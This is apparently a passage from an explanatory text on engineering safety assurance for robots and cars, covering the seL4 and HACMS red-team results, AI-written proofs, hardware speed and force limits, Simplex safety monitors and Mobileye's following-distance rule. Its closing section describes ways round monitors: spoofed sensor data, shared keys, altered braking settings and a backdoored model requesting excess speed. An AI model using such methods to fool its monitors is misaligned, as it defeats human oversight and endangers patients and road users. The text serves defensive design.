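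The attackers had all the design documents, the source code and the finished program files. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that they had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter. When they failed, the team gave them full control of the camera's virtual machine, but they still couldn't get out of it. In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight, with people on board. Hostile camera software tried to change the helicopter's route, and a virus from a USB device tried to spread through the mission computer. Neither affected the aircraft's safe operation.

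Cofer and colleagues report that the attackers found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts. This is impressive because real attackers rarely get this much help. DARPA goes further, writing that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. But the guarantee has conditions, and Klein and colleagues concede that the argument connecting the kernel's proof to the whole aircraft's security was still informal. The helicopter's flight computer also ran a commercial operating system with no such proof, and relied on the mission computer to keep attackers away.

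#### What the two proofs take for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the kernel's conditions openly, which makes them easier to examine.

| Assumption about | The ethical layer on the grid | seL4 and the HACMS aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The robot moves exactly as ordered and can reach any square in one step | The processor works as specified and nobody has tampered with it. About 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct |
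| Sensors | The robot knows where everyone is and predicts the results of its actions correctly | None about whether the data are true. A hijacked camera program can still send false data |
| Specification | Somebody has ranked the harms correctly | The list of permissions is the right one, and every command from an authorised user is legitimate |

A device that writes directly to memory, as many cameras and network chips do, could overwrite the kernel. The builder therefore has to verify its driver or add hardware that restricts where the device can write.

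For some processors, seL4's developers also check the compiled kernel against the C code automatically, so they don't have to trust the compiler. If a compiler like Thompson's secretly added a backdoor, the check should fail.

The assumption about authorised users matters most for hostile programming. Cofer and colleagues accepted even commands that would crash the aircraft, because they didn't want to limit what a military operator might choose to do. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) criticises the quadcopter's autopilot on similar grounds, because the autopilot's guarantee covers only malformed messages. A dismissed employee whose password still works can send a correctly formed message. The hospital needs a different specification, under which nobody can order the robot to exceed 1.5 m/s.

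### How AI has changed the cost of proof

The first proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, which few robot makers could afford. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

AI tools now write some of these proofs. Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small language model that proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result they cite is 27.06%, on a smaller selection of theorems. A company can run the model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send its code to an AI provider. But people had already stated and proved these theorems, so the test doesn't show that the model could plan a new proof as large as seL4's. According to *PROMISE* (2026), such methods are still far from scaling to large projects.

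The results for control problems are more striking, although the problems are smaller. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, a proof program for systems in which software controls something physical. GPT-5 proposed a proof, KeYmaera X checked it, and if it failed, GPT-5 summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. Together they proved all five test problems, none of which KeYmaera X's own automation had solved. Each took at most eight runs and $24 of AI use. One problem concerned a train with air brakes. Another concerned a reactor's cooling system and had taken a human expert three days.

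The researchers chose these problems themselves, and they are mathematical models, not the software of a real train. Still, the price suggests that proof is becoming realistic for small components such as a speed limiter. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, July 2026) also presents an open library of proved results about control, which should give others a starting point.

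A builder doesn't have to trust an AI tool that writes a proof, because the proof checker rejects wrong steps, but someone still has to read the statement the tool proved. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, such as by requiring a speed both below 0 and above 1, any conclusion follows from them, including a false one. Proof programs also have placeholder commands that let an author skip a step. Zhang and colleagues did not count proofs that contained these commands, and an inspector should search for them too.

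#### Comparing a real controller with its proof

Such proofs often describe a simplified model and not the program in the vehicle. Ishii (2026) deals with this weakness in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*. He modelled the part of Autoware that steers a car along a planned path, allowing any steering and acceleration within certain limits, and proved that a car within those limits reaches its target point to a stated accuracy. He then recorded the real Autoware software driving in simulators and checked whether it had kept to the limits.

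It came within about 0.2 to 0.4 m of its target positions and 0.8 m/s of its target speeds. The recordings cover simple journeys on one map of Tokyo, so the real program could still break the limits somewhere else. The check also runs after the drive, so it can't stop the car, and it covers only how well the car follows a path. If the planner chooses a path that would hit a pedestrian, a proved controller will still follow that path accurately.

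The abstract of a keynote at the 2026 seL4 summit makes the general point that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". So a builder also needs limits that still work when some of the software is wrong.

### Limits in the motors and brakes

The hospital's assurance case included the claim that harm stays within a stated limit if everything else fails. The strongest evidence for this claim comes from parts that no program can change.

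An electric motor's top speed depends mainly on its voltage, and its torque, or turning force, on its current. The builder can therefore choose a battery and gears that give the robot a top speed of about 1.5 m/s on a level floor, and fit a circuit that limits the current. Suppose the wheels have a radius of 0.1 m and the circuit limits their combined torque to 8 newton-metres. The robot can then push with at most

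8 ÷ 0.1 = 80 newtons

This is enough to accelerate 40 kg at 2 m/s² and to climb a gentle ramp. If the robot pinned someone against a wall, the steady push would be about the weight of 8 kg, although the first impact could be much harder. The robot could exceed 1.5 m/s going down a ramp, so it needs a brake that engages at a set speed.

A firmware update can change a number stored in the motor controller's firmware, so that number is not a hardware limit, although makers often describe it as one. To test the limit, an inspector can load software that commands full power and measure the speed and force.

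An emergency stop should also work without software. Pressing the button breaks the circuit that feeds the motors, and springs then apply the brakes. The inspector should test it while the main computer is sending full-speed commands. But someone has to be close enough to press the button, and the robot travels another 1.5 m in the second a person takes to react. A bumper and a safety-rated laser scanner, wired to the same circuit, can react much sooner.

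#### How much room the robot needs

The scanner has to detect people far enough away for the robot to stop. If v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², that is 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 m.

| Situation | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| As designed | 0.86 m |
| At half the speed | 0.29 m |
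| Brakes weakened to 60% of their force | 1.24 m |
| Wet floor that halves the braking | 1.43 m |

The third row could result from the invented firmware that weakens the brakes after 5,000 hours. A scanner set for 0.86 m would then trigger 38 cm too late. The robot should therefore measure its braking regularly and lower its speed if the brakes get weaker.

Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s also covers 1.43 m in the 0.95 seconds the robot needs to stop, so the scanner has to detect her at least 2.29 m away. If a patient may step out of a doorway half a metre ahead, the robot has to pass that door at about 1.07 m/s or slower, even if he then stands still.

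### A simple controller that takes over

A trained model may drive better than any program that a builder could prove safe. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, lets the builder use both. A complex controller normally drives, and a simple one can take over to bring the machine to safety. A small switching program lets the complex controller continue only if the simple one could still prevent harm after the next step.

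Suppose the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s with a bed 1 m ahead, and the switching program checks every 0.1 seconds. If the trained model outputs a command to stay at 1.2 m/s, the robot will be 0.88 m from the bed at the next check and would need 0.60 m to stop, so the switching program allows it. If the command is for 1.5 m/s, the robot might be only 0.85 m away and need 0.86 m, so the switching program hands control to the simple controller, which brakes.

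The switching program works the same way whether the model's request for more speed comes from a backdoor, a bad objective or an ordinary mistake. Only the switching program, the simple controller and the parts they depend on need a proof, and they can be short. If a controller does more than brake, the builder should also limit how strongly it amplifies disturbances, as described earlier.

The switching program is one kind of safety monitor, a separate component that checks commands while the machine runs and can block them or stop the machine. PROTEA, the plan checker described earlier, does a similar job, but it relies on a language model's judgement, so it can't give the same assurance as a monitor that compares two distances.

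A monitor can share a computer with the software it checks if a kernel such as seL4 keeps them apart. This is becoming more practical. seL4 (2025) reports that the share of supported Arm platforms with a verified kernel rose from 13% to 90% in a year. Barry (2026) reports that seL4's security proofs now extend to 64-bit Arm processors. A separate processor with its own power supply is still simpler to inspect.

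Braking to a halt is a good fallback for a slow robot in a corridor but a poor one for a car in the fast lane. The car's simple controller may have to steer to the roadside, which requires working sensors and much more code.

### Following distance for cars

Cars need a distance rule that takes the vehicle ahead into account. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed one as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rule assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts and then brakes more gently. The minimum gap is

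gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car ahead, t the reaction time, a the strongest acceleration of the car behind during that time, b the braking it can guarantee, and B the hardest braking of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The gap is

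10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

This is about two seconds of driving, close to what many driving schools teach. If the assumptions hold and the car behind responds as required, it provably won't hit the car ahead. RSS also has rules for side gaps, right of way and blocked views.

Critics usually object that nobody knows the right numbers. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that braking depends on the slope and the road surface, which can differ between the two cars' positions. If a wet road reduces b to 3 while the car ahead still brakes at 8 on a dry patch, the gap has to be 58.8 m.

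The car ahead can also stop faster than any brakes allow, by hitting a stationary lorry. The car behind would then need a gap of 65.4 m. With a gap of 40.4 m, it would still be doing about 14 m/s (51 km/h) when it hit the wreck. If a builder assumes the worst about everything, the car will leave very long gaps, and other drivers will keep pulling into them.

RSS also depends on the car measuring distances and speeds correctly. Its concept of responsibility is narrower than safety, because a car can follow every rule and still be in a crash that somebody else caused.

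These numbers are stored settings, so somebody can change them. If b is changed from 4 to 8, the required gap falls from 40.4 m to 12.8 m. The proof remains valid and the monitor reports no violation, even though the car may be unable to brake that hard. An inspector should therefore compare the stored values with the car's braking measured on a track.

### Ways around the limits

A monitor can't reliably enforce a limit if its sensor data is false. Suppose the wheel controller's firmware reports 0.75 m/s when the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s. The monitor calculates a stopping distance of 0.29 m instead of 0.86 m and lets the robot get much too close to an obstacle. The monitor should measure speed with its own sensor and stop the robot if the two values disagree. An attacker who feeds false signals to the laser scanner can also hide a person from both the planner and the monitor if both rely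 on that scanner. False scanner signals don't affect a bumper switch, but it reacts only on contact.

A monitor adds little protection against sabotage if the same company wrote the planner, or if one password gives access to both. Having separate companies write them reduces this risk only if the companies also use separate keys and update servers.

Independent teams can still make the same honest mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, went through a million tests. The programs were individually reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. A monitor is more likely to catch a planner's mistakes if it does a different, simpler calculation.

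A robot can cause harm by stopping, though most monitors treat standing still as safe. If it stops in a hospital doorway, it can delay a resuscitation team, and its spring brakes make it hard to push away. The hospital should insist on a lever that releases the brakes by hand. The monitor also creates a new risk, because an attacker who can trigger it can stop every robot in the building.

Limits can also guard against some of this harm. For instance, a separate timer could call a nurse if a medicine hasn't arrived within 15 minutes. But the timer can't deliver the medicine, and if a robot is holding a patient in the air, both stopping and letting go may be unsafe.

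Limits on speed and force do not prevent harm that a robot can do while obeying them, such as bringing the wrong medicine or recording a conversation while parked. The laboratory robot that made a player lose by pointing to the wrong button would have stayed within every limit in this section.

A builder can add checks for some of these cases. The drawer could have a separate lock that opens only if the barcode on the medicine matches the patient's wristband. For a robot that directs visitors, a separate program could compare each gesture with the floor plan and the ward the visitor asked for. Each check needs a trustworthy record of the right answer, and someone has to anticipate the harm. If the robot gives advice on a question the hospital has no agreed answer to, a monitor has nothing to compare the advice with.
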